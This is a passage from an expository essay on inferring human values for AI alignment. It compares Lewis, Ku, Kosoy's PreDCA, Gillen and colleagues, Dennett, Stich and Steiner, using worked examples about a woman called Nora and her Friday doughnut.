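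This revision allows for lasting mistakes. Rationalization alone implies that Nora's Friday doughnut is the best choice by her own standards. On Lewis's revised view, she may still want to be healthy if she has a brain state that makes most people look after their health, even though it hardly affects her. The revision has limits, since Lewis required such failures to be exceptional, and most people give in at the interval now and then. He also accepted that if people's hardware differed enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl.

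### Ku's decision algorithm

June Ku turned a similar idea into code. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku, 2019), she assumes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The model includes every state a brain can be in and what each state leads to for every input. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), Ku's outline, explains how the AI uses this model.

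The AI considers candidate decision algorithms, formal objects whose states include credences, or degrees of belief, and preferences. For each candidate it looks for a map *f* from brain states to the states of the algorithm. Two routes must always arrive at the same result. One lets the brain run for a moment and then translates, and the other translates first and then lets the algorithm run. If T is the brain's transition and D is the algorithm's, the condition is roughly

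f(T(b)) = D(f(b)) for every brain state b.

An invented brain with four states shows how much this rules out. When nothing happens, the brain alternates between states 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4. If it sees a sign saying "closed", state 1 leads to 4 and state 2 leads to 3, while 3 and 4 keep alternating. A map can group the four states into two pairs in three ways.

| Grouping | No sign | Sign | Do the two routes agree? |
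|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | The brain stays in its pair | It moves to 3–4, or stays there | Yes |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | It changes pair | It changes pair | Yes |
| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | It changes pair | From 1 it stays in its pair, from 4 it changes | No |

Grouping 1 with 4 fails because the next step depends on a difference that the map has thrown away. Grouping 1 with 2 gives a memory of whether the sign has appeared, which could be a belief about the hall. Grouping 1 with 3 gives a clock that ticks whatever the brain sees. Both are really there in the brain's workings, so the AI needs further criteria to choose a decision algorithm. Ku has four:

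- The algorithm should compress the brain's transitions, so that a short description accounts for a lot of what the brain does.
- Its credences should be coherent. A brain that is 80 per cent sure that the hall is open should be 20 per cent sure that it isn't. The credences should also fit the causal models that the brain itself represents.
- It should be instrumentally rational, choosing what serves its preferences given its credences.
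- It should be ambitious and explain as much of the brain as possible.

The last criterion is necessary because a map that sends all brain states to a single state explains nothing, yet it always passes the test of the two routes and has the shortest possible description.

Coherence and rationality constrain the interpretation in much the same way as Lewis's principles, and Ku also speaks of maximising charity. These criteria favour the memory over the clock if the memory makes sense of what the brain does next, such as going home. But they do not settle which pair of states to call "open". Suppose the interpreter swaps the two names and also reverses the desire. The brain is then interpreted as concluding from the sign that the hall is open, and going home because it wants to avoid dancing. Its behaviour is just as rational as before.

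The assignment of content may break such ties. The simplest symbols in Ku's scheme are sense data, which refer to their own occurrence. More complex symbols get their content from logical and causal combinations of these. In the discussion of her later talk, *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* (2021), Ku said that a brain can refer to external things because of how it reasons. If its workings are easier to explain when a symbol means "the cause of this and that sensory state" than when it means only "this sensory state", the symbol refers to the cause. A symbol that the brain connects with reading "closed" and pushing at locked doors would therefore be a poor candidate for "open".

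Content of this kind depends on what goes on in the head. Lewis also wanted his interpretation to cover only that part of belief. He used Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who thinks that a city he has heard of as Londres is pretty. Which city he is thinking of depends on his surroundings. His psychology would have been the same if he had been connected to Bristol in the same way. Ku's AI first finds the content, then uses its model of the world to work out what the content refers to.

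### From the algorithm to values

The decision algorithm Ku fits to a brain includes higher-order preferences about what to value and how to decide. The AI simulates possible continuations of the person and combines their utility functions, rather than using the person's current preferences unchanged. It gives more weight to continuations that are more likely, that better satisfy the person's own higher-order criteria, and that have changed less for unrelated reasons. It then applies a social welfare function, a rule for combining the utilities of several people, to the results from all the brains.

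If Nora stops caring about doughnuts because she has decided that her tastes should serve her health, the change counts as progress. If she stops because the hall's fryer once caught fire and she now associates doughnuts with smoke, Ku would call that a distortion. A commenter objected that "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying higher-order criteria. This definition is clear, but using it requires finding those criteria in the brain, and they are probably harder to find than a liking for sugar.

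Ku gives priority to these higher-order criteria, unlike researchers who want to collect a person's small judgements. In the 2021 discussion, she said that conscious desires and first-order views matter little unless people endorse them by the standards they appeal to in reflection. Nora's liking for doughnuts might therefore appear in the decision algorithm but have almost no influence on the final utility function. If Nora has never reflected on doughnuts, the result will depend on which continuations the AI simulates.

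The code is unusually explicit for a theory of this kind. Ku wrote in 2019 that about 42 per cent of its procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. The only uncomputable quantity she knew of in the code was Kolmogorov complexity, which she thought a finite approximation could replace. The rest should be computable in principle, though running it is far beyond any real machine. The tests can therefore catch programming errors, but they cannot show whether the criteria would pick out the right beliefs in a brain.

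### Which programs does the universe run?

Ku's AI starts with the brains already separated from everything else. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, wants a method that can also find the agents. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel begin with a fault in the standard theory of ideal agents. The theory draws a sharp line between the agent and its environment, but physics contains no such line. An agent of the standard kind therefore has to add to its picture of physics a rule for which physical events count as its own observations.

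Kosoy and Appel argue that this distorts the agent's reasoning. "Every pixel of my camera goes black" is a very simple event when described in terms of the agent's observations. A hypothesis on which the laws of physics change when this happens is therefore not much more complex than one on which they stay the same, so the agent may be seriously unsure whether covering its camera with a towel would change the laws of physics.

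In this formalism, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the output of every program. The formalism is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability-like measures, rather than the single distribution an ordinary agent would use. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, a program runs if its output could not have been different unless the physical facts were also different.

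The till at the doughnut stall multiplies 17 by 24 and shows 408. If the multiplication program had returned 409, the display would have shown 409, so the till runs that program. The stall would look the same whatever the millionth prime was, so it doesn't run a program that computes that prime. Nora's decision about the doughnut is also a program in this sense, because if it had returned "no", her hand would have stayed in her pocket.

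In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent's values are also about which programs run. This lets the agent keep its values when it changes its theory of physics. But they noticed that the formalism puts odd constraints on the agent's utility function. One of these, the monotonicity principle, prevents the agent from treating the running of an additional computation as a loss. That would be a serious defect in an AI meant to adopt Nora's values, because her wish not to be in pain is, in these terms, a wish that certain computations not run. Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism, a 2025 version of the theory, is meant to do without this principle.

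Once the AI has a list of running programs, it needs to know which of them are agents and what they want. Kosoy's measure of how well a program pursues a utility function U is

g = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the program's own policy].

A program that does better than all but one in 1,024 random policies has a g of 10. To infer what an agent wants, Kosoy proposes that the probability of a utility function is proportional to

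2^(−K) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well],

which is the same as 2^(g − K). Here K is the utility function's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The most probable goal is therefore one that the agent serves well and that takes few words to state. Kosoy was fairly confident about g, but described the second formula as a best guess after a short time thinking.

The formulas belong to a larger proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, or PreDCA. The AI first looks for its precursors, agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These include the person who switched it on and perhaps a cat that could have chewed through the cable. To pick out its user from among them, the AI applies other tests, such as whether a precursor fits a rough scientific model of human thinking and how directly that precursor could affect the AI. Finally, it infers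 the utility function the user had before the AI existed and acts to maximise it, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants later.

### An example with 65,536 policies

Suppose Nora has 65,536 possible policies for her evening, all equally likely under random choice. Her own policy is one of 64 that get her to the dance and onto the last bus. The description lengths in the table are invented.

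| Goal | K | Policies that do at least as well as Nora's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance and catch the bus | 5 | 64 | 32 |
| Nothing matters | 2 | 65,536 | 1/4 |
| Do exactly what this agent does | 20 | 1 | 1/16 |
| The reverse of dancing and catching the bus | 6 | 65,536 | 1/64 |

For the goal of dancing and catching the bus, the share of policies that do at least as well is 64/65,536, or 1/1,024. The score is 1/32 divided by 1/1,024, which is 32. If these were the only four goals, this one would have a probability of about 99 per cent.

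"Do exactly what this agent does" fits Nora perfectly, but the score penalises it for its long description. The reversed goal takes only one more bit to describe than the original, but it scores low because every other policy achieves it at least as well as Nora's does.

The original goal scores 2,048 times as high as the reversed one. Simplicity contributes a factor of 2, and the other 1,024 comes from dividing by the share of policies that do at least as well. Dividing by that share assumes that Nora is competent. A researcher who thought that she reliably got the opposite of what she wanted would divide by the share that do at least as *badly*. The reversed goal would then score 1/64 × 1,024 = 16, and the original would score 1/32. Nora's behaviour doesn't favour either formula. Kosoy's formula avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described because it contains a fairly reasonable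 normative assumption.

The assumption can still lead the AI to mistake a weakness for a value. Suppose Nora wants to stay healthy but has a doughnut every Friday at the interval, and that 4,096 of the 65,536 policies are at least as good for her health as hers. With K = 5, the goal of health scores 1/32 × 16 = 1/2. The goal "stay healthy, except for a doughnut at the interval" is more complicated, say K = 9, but only 64 policies do at least as well by it, so it scores 1/512 × 1,024 = 2. The AI would conclude that the doughnut is probably part of what she values. In general, an exception that adds *k* bits raises the score if it divides the share of policies that are at least as good by more than 2ᵏ, and an exception for a regular habit will often do that.

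Observing a person for longer can make the result worse. One reader of the proposal suggested that if a person's actions outnumber the bits needed to describe their brain, the best-scoring goal may be to act exactly like that brain. Over ten evenings like Nora's there are 2¹⁶⁰ policies, of which 2⁶⁰ get her to every dance and every bus. The goal of dancing and catching the bus scores 2⁹⁵, while the goal of exact imitation scores 2¹⁴⁰ if the same 20 bits still describe everything she does. Exact imitation scores higher because dancing and catching the bus leave many choices open, such as which door to use, and each additional evening adds more such choices.

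A different assumption about random policies would remove this result. If simple policies are more likely than complicated ones, a policy that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻²⁰. The goal of imitating that policy takes about as many bits to describe, so the goal's score cannot rise much above 1, however many evenings the AI observes. The choice of prior, the distribution from which the random policies are drawn, therefore matters as much as the choice of which utility functions count as simple.

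### Looking for the operator inside an AI's world-model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (Gillen and colleagues, 2022) adapts Kosoy's formula to an AI that plans by searching through actions in a learned model of the world. The AI trains this model only to predict observations. An "agentometer" and a recognition program then search the model for the policy of the AI's operator, the person it is supposed to serve. A "utiliscope" uses the formula to turn that policy into a probability distribution over utility functions. The AI can draw on everything its world-model contains about people, including psychology and neuroscience, not only on what it has seen the operator do.

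Gillen and colleagues expect the formula to handle human mistakes well, because a lower g should explain them better than a more complicated utility function with odd exceptions. This holds for mistakes that are hard to describe, but the doughnut at the interval is easy to describe, so the formula favours the utility function with an exception for it. They say that the balance between simplicity and competence probably shouldn't be one to one, and that researchers should find it by testing on simple agents. They also suggest that the probability should fall again when g becomes very high, since people are intelligent but far from perfect. That would count against interpreting Nora's doughnut as a perfect choice, though someone would have to decide how imperfect to expect her to be.

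They were unsure which worlds the AI should use when it compares Nora's policy with random ones. This matters in the kitchen example. Suppose her friend names the cupboard with the coffee in it and is right 90 per cent of the time. Nora can always open the left cupboard, always open the right, follow her friend's advice or do the opposite. Over many possible worlds, following the advice gets her coffee 90 per cent of the time, more often than the other three policies do. Only 1/4 of the policies do at least that well, so "wants coffee" has a g of 2, while "wants tea" has a g of 0.

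Suppose the AI uses only what it knows about this evening, when the friend wrongly said "left". Nora follows the advice and gets tea. If she wants coffee, all four policies do at least as well as hers, and g is 0. If she wants tea, only half of them do, and g is 1. The AI would infer that she wants tea, because it would treat her false belief as either incompetence or a different desire. Averaging over many worlds gives her credit for a reasonable belief that happened to be false. But Gillen and colleagues point out that a prior that favours simple worlds would judge people mostly by how they would do in extremely simple, unrealistic ones.

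The formula returns a utility function and leaves Nora's beliefs implicit in her policy. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model, which is something like a set of beliefs, can be extracted from its policy alone. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate its model must be. This supports the idea that a capable person has a world-model to find. But the result concerns agents whose goals the researcher knows, and it too relies on their competence, so it is less informative about a person who is bad at something and has an inaccurate picture of it.

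Gillen and colleagues implemented a simple example of their method, with very small sets of utility functions, policies and environments. They did not know, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running in a neural network's world-model. The bridge transform would do this for an AI whose beliefs had the form that Kosoy and Appel describe, but a trained network's beliefs don't have that form.

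A commenter asked why researchers with a working agentometer would need such precise mathematics, when they could see which set of preferences became active while the AI was talking to its operator. The commenter added that the agentometer would presumably stop working if a very advanced AI stopped representing the operator as an agent. This seems a fair criticism of how the proposal divides the work, since most of the difficulty is in finding the operator's policy, and the formula applies only after that.

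### When several accounts fit, or none fits well

All these methods need far more computation than anyone has. Ku's compares every candidate algorithm with a brain's response to all possible inputs, and Kosoy's compares an agent with the whole space of policies. Ku argues that a definition doesn't have to be practical, since an AI can aim at the defined quantity and estimate it from ordinary evidence about people. This is a good reply if the definition is correct, but the usual way to check a definition is to apply it to cases, and nobody can apply these to even one human brain. In the small examples above, the results already depend heavily on details such as the choice of prior.

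Even unlimited computation might not produce a single answer. Quine and Davidson, whose work gave rise to Lewis's problem, held that the evidence never fixes one correct interpretation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. Lewis agreed that no interpretation fits all the principles perfectly, and that different ways of balancing them may give different results. One of his examples was the confused desires of a compulsive thief, and Nora at the interval is a milder case. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both fit all the principles *perfectly* and still ascribe different beliefs and desires. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, it would only show that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

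This is less comforting for an AI designer than it was for Lewis, because the designer has to write the principles down before the AI uses them. Lewis also suggested two ways to describe Karl when several schemes tie: Karl has either only the attitudes on which the schemes agree, or all the attitudes that any of them assigns. An AI that used only the agreed attitudes would know less about Nora but would be less likely to act on one that the method assigned to her by accident. Kosoy's formula gives each utility function a probability, so an AI could also keep several and avoid actions that would be very bad under any of the more likely ones.

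A deeper difficulty is that people may fit none of the candidates well. Gillen and colleagues think it more likely that people are imperfect but fairly good maximisers of some utility function, in which case the method should find something close to it, given a good prior and an accurate model of the operator. The other possibility they describe is that people score so low on every utility function they would endorse that the method returns a simple function whose best outcomes they would reject. They say this needs testing. One test would be to give the method a simulated person with several small, conflicting preferences and no overall utility function, and see whether it returned a compromise the person could accept or only the preference that was simplest to describe.

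## Finding beliefs by interpreting people as people do

When Nora looks past her friends at the doughnut stall, they know what she wants without examining her brain. They treat her as someone with beliefs and desires and ask what such a person would do. Some researchers want an AI to learn this everyday skill instead of searching her brain for states that fit a formal definition.

### Dennett's three stances

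Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- The **physical stance** uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
- The **design stance** assumes that the thing works as its designer intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. This stops working if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.
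- The **intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on both.

The observer credits Nora with the truths that matter to her and that her experience has made available. She has stood in front of the poster, so the observer assumes she believes that the hall closes at two. She could also have counted the people wearing glasses, but she had no reason to, so the observer doesn't assume she knows how many there are. A false belief needs an explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, Nora wrongly thinks the coffee is on the left because her friend said so and she knows that her friend is usually reliable. Bizarre or harmful desires also need an explanation, unlike desires for food, comfort or entertainment. The observer starts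 by assuming that Nora is perfectly rational and assumes less rationality where necessary.

These rules resemble Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl, but Dennett makes predictive success part of what a belief is. On his view, if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in many situations, the system is a believer, and it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. Whether the strategy works is an objective matter, even though an observer can choose whether to use it.

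Dennett answers the objection that almost anything would then have beliefs by asking whether the stance adds predictive power. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move, but everyone knew that already. The stance adds a great deal of predictive power when applied to people. Suppose someone overhears a woman on the telephone learning that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asking him to buy wine. The listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. Martians with a perfect command of physics could predict this only by calculating the car's path through every junction. They would also miss a real pattern, because the husband could have driven another way or bought the wine elsewhere and the evening would have gone much the same.

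### Beliefs as patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what kind of thing a belief is by comparing it to a pattern in a picture. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black bars. A printer then gets some of the dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions at about ten bits each takes far fewer. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits plus a short description of the bars. If half are wrong, no code saves any bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

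By this rule, Nora's liking for doughnuts is real if it shortens the description of what she does on Fridays, even if it doesn't fit every Friday. Her brain need not contain anything structured like the sentence "doughnuts are good". The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were real only if such structures existed in the brain. Dennett suspects that much of the apparent exactness of beliefs comes from language. In *True Believers* he imagines a diner who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The diner had no number in mind, but people often have to state their wishes more exactly than they hold them. A researcher who relies on what Nora says could therefore record a more definite desire than she had.

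Two different patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do. Each expects some errors, and both win money over the long run. They may still disagree about particular cases, even about whether she will kill herself, and there may be no deeper fact that settles which of them has found her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because Brown and Jones make different predictions.

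Something similar could happen with Nora. One friend sees a careful woman who sometimes lapses at the interval, and another sees a woman who enjoys herself and is occasionally prudent. Their predictions of what she does might be right equally often, though on different Fridays. An AI trying to help her would act differently depending on which friend it learned from.

*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test should exclude interpretations of Nora that need a long list of special cases. It probably wouldn't exclude the interpretation that she wants to be ill and always fails, because the two minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument add almost nothing to the program's length.

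### Stich's objection

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, written when Dennett's theory was about a dozen years old, Stich (2011) argues that the theory can't describe ordinary irrationality. An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never contradicts herself. People fall short of this all the time, and others can easily say how. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, the customer concludes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a thief.

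Desires raise the same difficulty. Stich describes a man who knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but wants the bar at the checkout anyway and eats it. An ideally rational agent would not have this desire, so a theory of ideal agents cannot account for it. Nora's doughnut is a milder example. A value learner that could not account for such desires would go wrong where people most need it to distinguish a value from a weakness.

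Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The stricter one is that descriptions in terms of belief fail when people are irrational, so observers have to return to the design stance. Stich accepts this for bizarre failures but not for familiar ones such as bad arithmetic. He also does not accept that evolution must have made people nearly rational. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may have many false beliefs that make it safer.

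The softer reply is to allow for imperfect agents, with limited memory or reasoning, and use evidence to decide which imperfections a person has. Stich prefers this, but Dennett doubted it, comparing a permitted level of error to a chess rule that tolerates a certain number of illegal moves. He later agreed that people learn many generalisations about one another's failings, but insisted that these rest on a basic framework of rationality. *True Believers* adds that when someone deceives herself or seems to believe a contradiction, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes.

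Dennett can answer the lemonade stand example better with the idea of patterns with noise, because the boy's mistakes can be exceptions to a real pattern of giving the right change. The idea helps less with Nora's doughnut every Friday, because that is also a regular pattern. An observer who calls it noise has already decided that it isn't one of her values.

Stich's own account doesn't assume ideal rationality. On his account, someone who says that Nora believes the hall closes at two means that she is in a state similar to the one that would make the speaker sincerely say it does. People compare others with themselves, which is why they find familiar mistakes easy to describe and very strange ones hard. Unlike Nora's friends, an AI may have no human-like mind of its own to compare with hers. If Stich is right, it would then have to learn what people find familiar.

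### Why a strawberry needs more than physics

Steiner's proposal for an artificial intentional stance starts from this difficulty. Suppose Nora wants to eat a strawberry, and a designer adds her to an AI's model of physics as a special object with desires. The AI would still lack the concepts her desire is about, as it would with Steiner's wish to go to the gym.

"Strawberry" is a human way of grouping molecules, by what people can pick, buy and taste. "Eat" is a human concept too, since it describes what people do on purpose with food and not just the movement of matter into a body. The designer could add a special rule for strawberries and another for eating, but Nora might want to eat this one at home, later, with her friends, and each of these words would need its own rule too.

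Steiner connects this with the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, the actions that things make possible for someone. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may notice ways around it. Dennett mentions a biological example of the same dependence on the observer. A bird that eats insects follows them one at a time, but an anteater averages over the area where the ants are. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* suggests that human learning in general extracts patterns from the senses. On this view, "strawberry" would be a pattern that human senses and purposes pick out. The AI therefore needs a model of the whole world in terms of its affordances for Nora, not just a model of Nora.

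One well-known method, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has an AI play a game in which it tries to help a human whose goals it doesn't know. The method assumes that an agent produced the AI's evidence, but the whole universe contributed to it, including the camera, the table and the person who put the strawberry there. If an AI can model more of the universe than one person, Steiner argues, nothing guarantees that the agent it finds will be Nora. The AI has to pick out human-sized agents, and it must plan using the same model in which those people can be its partners, because even a perfect description of what Nora wants would be useless in a part of the AI that didn't influence its actions.

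### Why prediction alone may lead to the wrong level

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that learning to predict people is not enough for an AI to acquire the human way of seeing them. Steiner says that values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. If the AI has enough resources and the designer scores it only on prediction, training will push it towards descriptions more detailed than these.

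Dennett's discussion of the Game of Life shows why. The game is a grid of cells that are each on or off, and one simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer who saw it as a chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one, but would sometimes be wrong. Applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps would always give the correct move. If computing power is unlimited and only accuracy counts, the rule is the better choice, but using it doesn't require treating the computer as wanting to win.

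Real AIs have limited computing power, so they need shortcuts for modelling people. Steiner doubts that this limit is enough to lead them to the shortcuts people use. People's psychological theories have changed over history, so efficiency does not lead to a single way of describing people. An AI might find an efficient account of Nora that divided her into parts no person would recognise, so it needs information from people about how they understand each other. Its model must include enough detail to be accurate, but not so much that it stops describing her in terms of beliefs and desires.

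A designer might get this information from language, by training one model on both sensory data and human text and using the word "strawberry" to call up the concept. Steiner expected this to fail given enough resources and training for prediction, because the model would come to encode the world differently from people and so apply the word differently to new cases. He thought it might still be possible to make the approach work in practice. His argument concerns an extreme case, and experiments on learned models of people are needed to find out how far a particular trained model moves away from human concepts.

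### Would better generalisation be enough?

The reader who had asked Steiner why lower-level descriptions should be a problem also questioned whether value learning needed its own solution. Generalising from known cases to new ones is a central problem throughout machine learning. The reader argued that if advanced AI requires much better generalisation anyway, good methods will exist by the time anyone needs them for values. The methods wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI could look for all the reasonable ways to generalise from what Nora has said, construct cases where these give different answers, and ask her about those cases.

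Steiner answered that an algorithm alone does not determine how a system should generalise. He gave the example of dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Dropout helps with recognising images because it favours smooth boundaries between categories. People know that the boundaries they care about are usually smooth, but the training examples do not supply this knowledge. Similarly, an AI would need to get information from somewhere to extend "what Nora wants" as people would.

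He also distinguished several tasks that people call generalisation. Suppose a program learns to turn handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary. Reading another person's 17 is a new example of a familiar kind. Converting 21 to 10101 needs a new combination of the same five binary digits. Converting 33 to 100001 needs a sixth digit, which no training example used. A program can become very good at reading handwriting without learning to convert 33. It is harder still to do better than the examples, as when a program learns a game from mediocre players and ends up playing better than they do. Steiner thought that value learning needs these harder kinds of generalisation, and that progress on the simplest kind would not necessarily provide them.

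The reader replied that the missing knowledge could come from other tasks the AI had learned, and that children generalise from far fewer examples than machines do. He agreed that the harder kinds were the ones that mattered, but thought asking people about disputed cases could supply them. Steiner trusted the answers less, because people asked about a remote future may contradict themselves or say whatever protects their self-image.

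Both are partly right. Steiner's argument shows that the system needs information about how humans generalise, but it doesn't show that designers must supply it by hand, since a very large body of human writing contains a lot of it. Questions also help only if Nora can understand the disputed cases and has a view about them, which is more likely for a new kind of doughnut than for a new kind of society.

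### Competent preferences

Steiner later suggested a way to judge whether a preference belongs in a model of someone. A preference is *competent* if treating the person as an agent who has it is very useful for predicting their behaviour across a wide range of situations they might meet. If Nora's choice between one banana and two depended on the wording of the question, or on which of two arguments she had read first, a preference for two would not be very competent, even if she said she had it.

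A rough measure of a model's competence is

competence = bits of prediction gained − bits of model complexity,

where the gain covers some chosen period. A model gains one bit when it doubles the probability given to what the person actually does. Suppose an observer with no model gives each option a probability of one half, and Nora takes two bananas nine times out of ten. A model that gives this choice 90 per cent gains about 0.53 bits per choice on average, so 75 choices gain about 40 bits.

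The other figures here are also invented:

| Model | Bits gained | Bits of complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora wants two bananas rather than one | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| She wants two, except when she is tired | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| She wants one, but reliably chooses the opposite | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| A physiological model of her nerves, muscles and blood sugar | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The physiological model scores best by a wide margin, although it contains no preferences. Steiner therefore compares only *agent-shaped* models, which describe the person as an agent with preferences. In this example, the result depends mostly on this restriction, which removes the model that predicts best and leaves the scoring to choose among the rest. The reversed model still scores within one bit of the sensible one, so the definition of "agent-shaped" would also have to exclude models in which people reliably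 choose what they don't want.

The length of the observation period also affects which preference scores higher. If the observer watches for ten times as long and the gains grow in proportion, the simple preference scores 400 − 10 = 390, while the one with the exception for tiredness scores 430 − 15 = 415. This may be an improvement for bananas, but for doughnuts it brings back the difficulty with Kosoy's formula, since the gain from describing a lasting weakness as a value will eventually exceed the penalty for doing so.

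Steiner says he can't yet define the set of agent-shaped models, but that they should have human limitations. Some physically possible sequence of movements by him would cure cancer, but his failure to perform it doesn't show that he likes cancer. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests another condition, that concepts such as belief and desire are legitimate only when they unify events that would otherwise seem unrelated. Wanting a banana can explain why Nora opens a cupboard, walks to a shop and asks a friend for a favour. "Wanting warmth" does not unify a similar range of events for a simple thermostat. This condition would be a sensible part of the definition, but it does not determine which of the patterns it picks out in Nora's behaviour are her values.

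A preference can be competent even if the person never gets what they want. Someone who has received one banana at a time all their life may still competently want two, if wanting two explains how they have reacted. Competence is also different from importance, since people may be confused about something they care deeply about and consistent about things that matter little to them. But Steiner thinks a preference can only be so important if it is almost useless for predicting the person.

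Competent preferences can also conflict, as when someone wants to eat bacon and to stay slim. Steiner calls a preference *one-sided* when the evidence overwhelmingly favours it over its opposite. For example, trainers once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they removed from their pool, and the dolphins began to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers obviously wanted a clean pool, not more pieces of rubbish. Nora's wish not to break her ankle is probably one-sided, but her attitude to doughnuts isn't. An AI could use competence to avoid clear mistakes, but it would still need to learn from her which of her habits she regards as weaknesses.

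These small models do not have to form a complete theory of Nora. Steiner compares them to the ideal gas law, which is incomplete but useful within limits. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, similarly argued in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief have meaning only in approximate theories, and that it is unfair to reject them because nobody can define them for every possible state of the world.

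### Facts, choices or parts of a model

Researchers who agree on all this can still disagree about whether an extraction of someone's values can be right or wrong. Armstrong distinguishes the intentional stance, which people take to predict someone, from a preference stance, which they take to learn what the person wants and satisfy it. His result with Mindermann shows that predicting someone well is not enough to learn what they want. He suggests that the two tasks feel alike to people because people's goals, their views of their own goals and their expectations of others evolved together. An AI without this shared machinery could predict everyone perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong says that it "would not be wrong".

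On his view, a designer chooses which features of a person's thinking to call preferences. Suppose the designer chooses the comparisons that Nora makes between situations she imagines. An AI can then make a factual mistake, for example by reporting that she compared dancing with sleeping when she never did. The designer's choice of definition can be better or worse for its purpose, or closer to or further from what other people would choose, but it can't be true or false.

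For Steiner, Nora's preferences are part of the model someone uses to understand her. An extraction can therefore be wrong if people would not accept the AI's model of her, or if another acceptable model predicts her much better. He doesn't think she has one true set of values, so an extraction can't be wrong merely for differing from such a set. When two acceptable models disagree, comparing many models of her is more useful than asking which is correct.

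Ku, whose algorithm looks for beliefs in the workings of the brain, thinks they are really there. In the discussion of her 2021 talk, she described herself as a functionalist. On her view, a physical state counts as a belief or desire if it plays the right role, and is then as real as any other state. An extraction could therefore be false even if it predicted Nora well and pleased everyone, including her.

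A commenter raised a view like Steiner's with Ku, using the example of a thermostat whose metal spring opens and closes a switch. Looking inside the thermostat is not enough to tell what its goal is, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replied that people's own reasoning is what lets them refer to external things.

Dennett's discussion of thermostats makes this example less troubling when applied to people. A simple thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As an engineer adds eyes, knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, the thermostat will work properly in fewer other places, until it is hard to imagine its states being about anything but the temperature of its room. Nora's brain is far richer, so there are probably few other surroundings in which it would work as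 well.

The commenter also imagined a being that knew all the physics of a human brain and could predict the person without mentioning beliefs. When Ku says that attributing a belief gives a better explanation, one can therefore ask for whom it is better. The commenter would want to tell the being to model people by people's own standards. Dennett can answer that the patterns are there whether or not the being cares about them. This supports Ku in clear cases, such as Nora's belief about when the hall closes. But if several patterns are equally real, the being can't work out from their existence alone which one to act on, so Armstrong and Steiner have good reason to say that people must choose.

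Stich uses another imaginary case to argue that what happens inside a person matters to whether they have beliefs. Suppose some apparent people turned out to be puppets that Martians controlled from a distance. Their behaviour would be as predictable as before, yet even Dennett granted that the discovery could overturn the claim that they were believers. Stich concludes that the ordinary concept of belief concerns the causes of behaviour and is not just a convenience for predicting it. He therefore accepts the risk that brain science might discover that people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. For value extraction, this is a reason to check a successful interpretation against the brain, even if people chose that interpretation.

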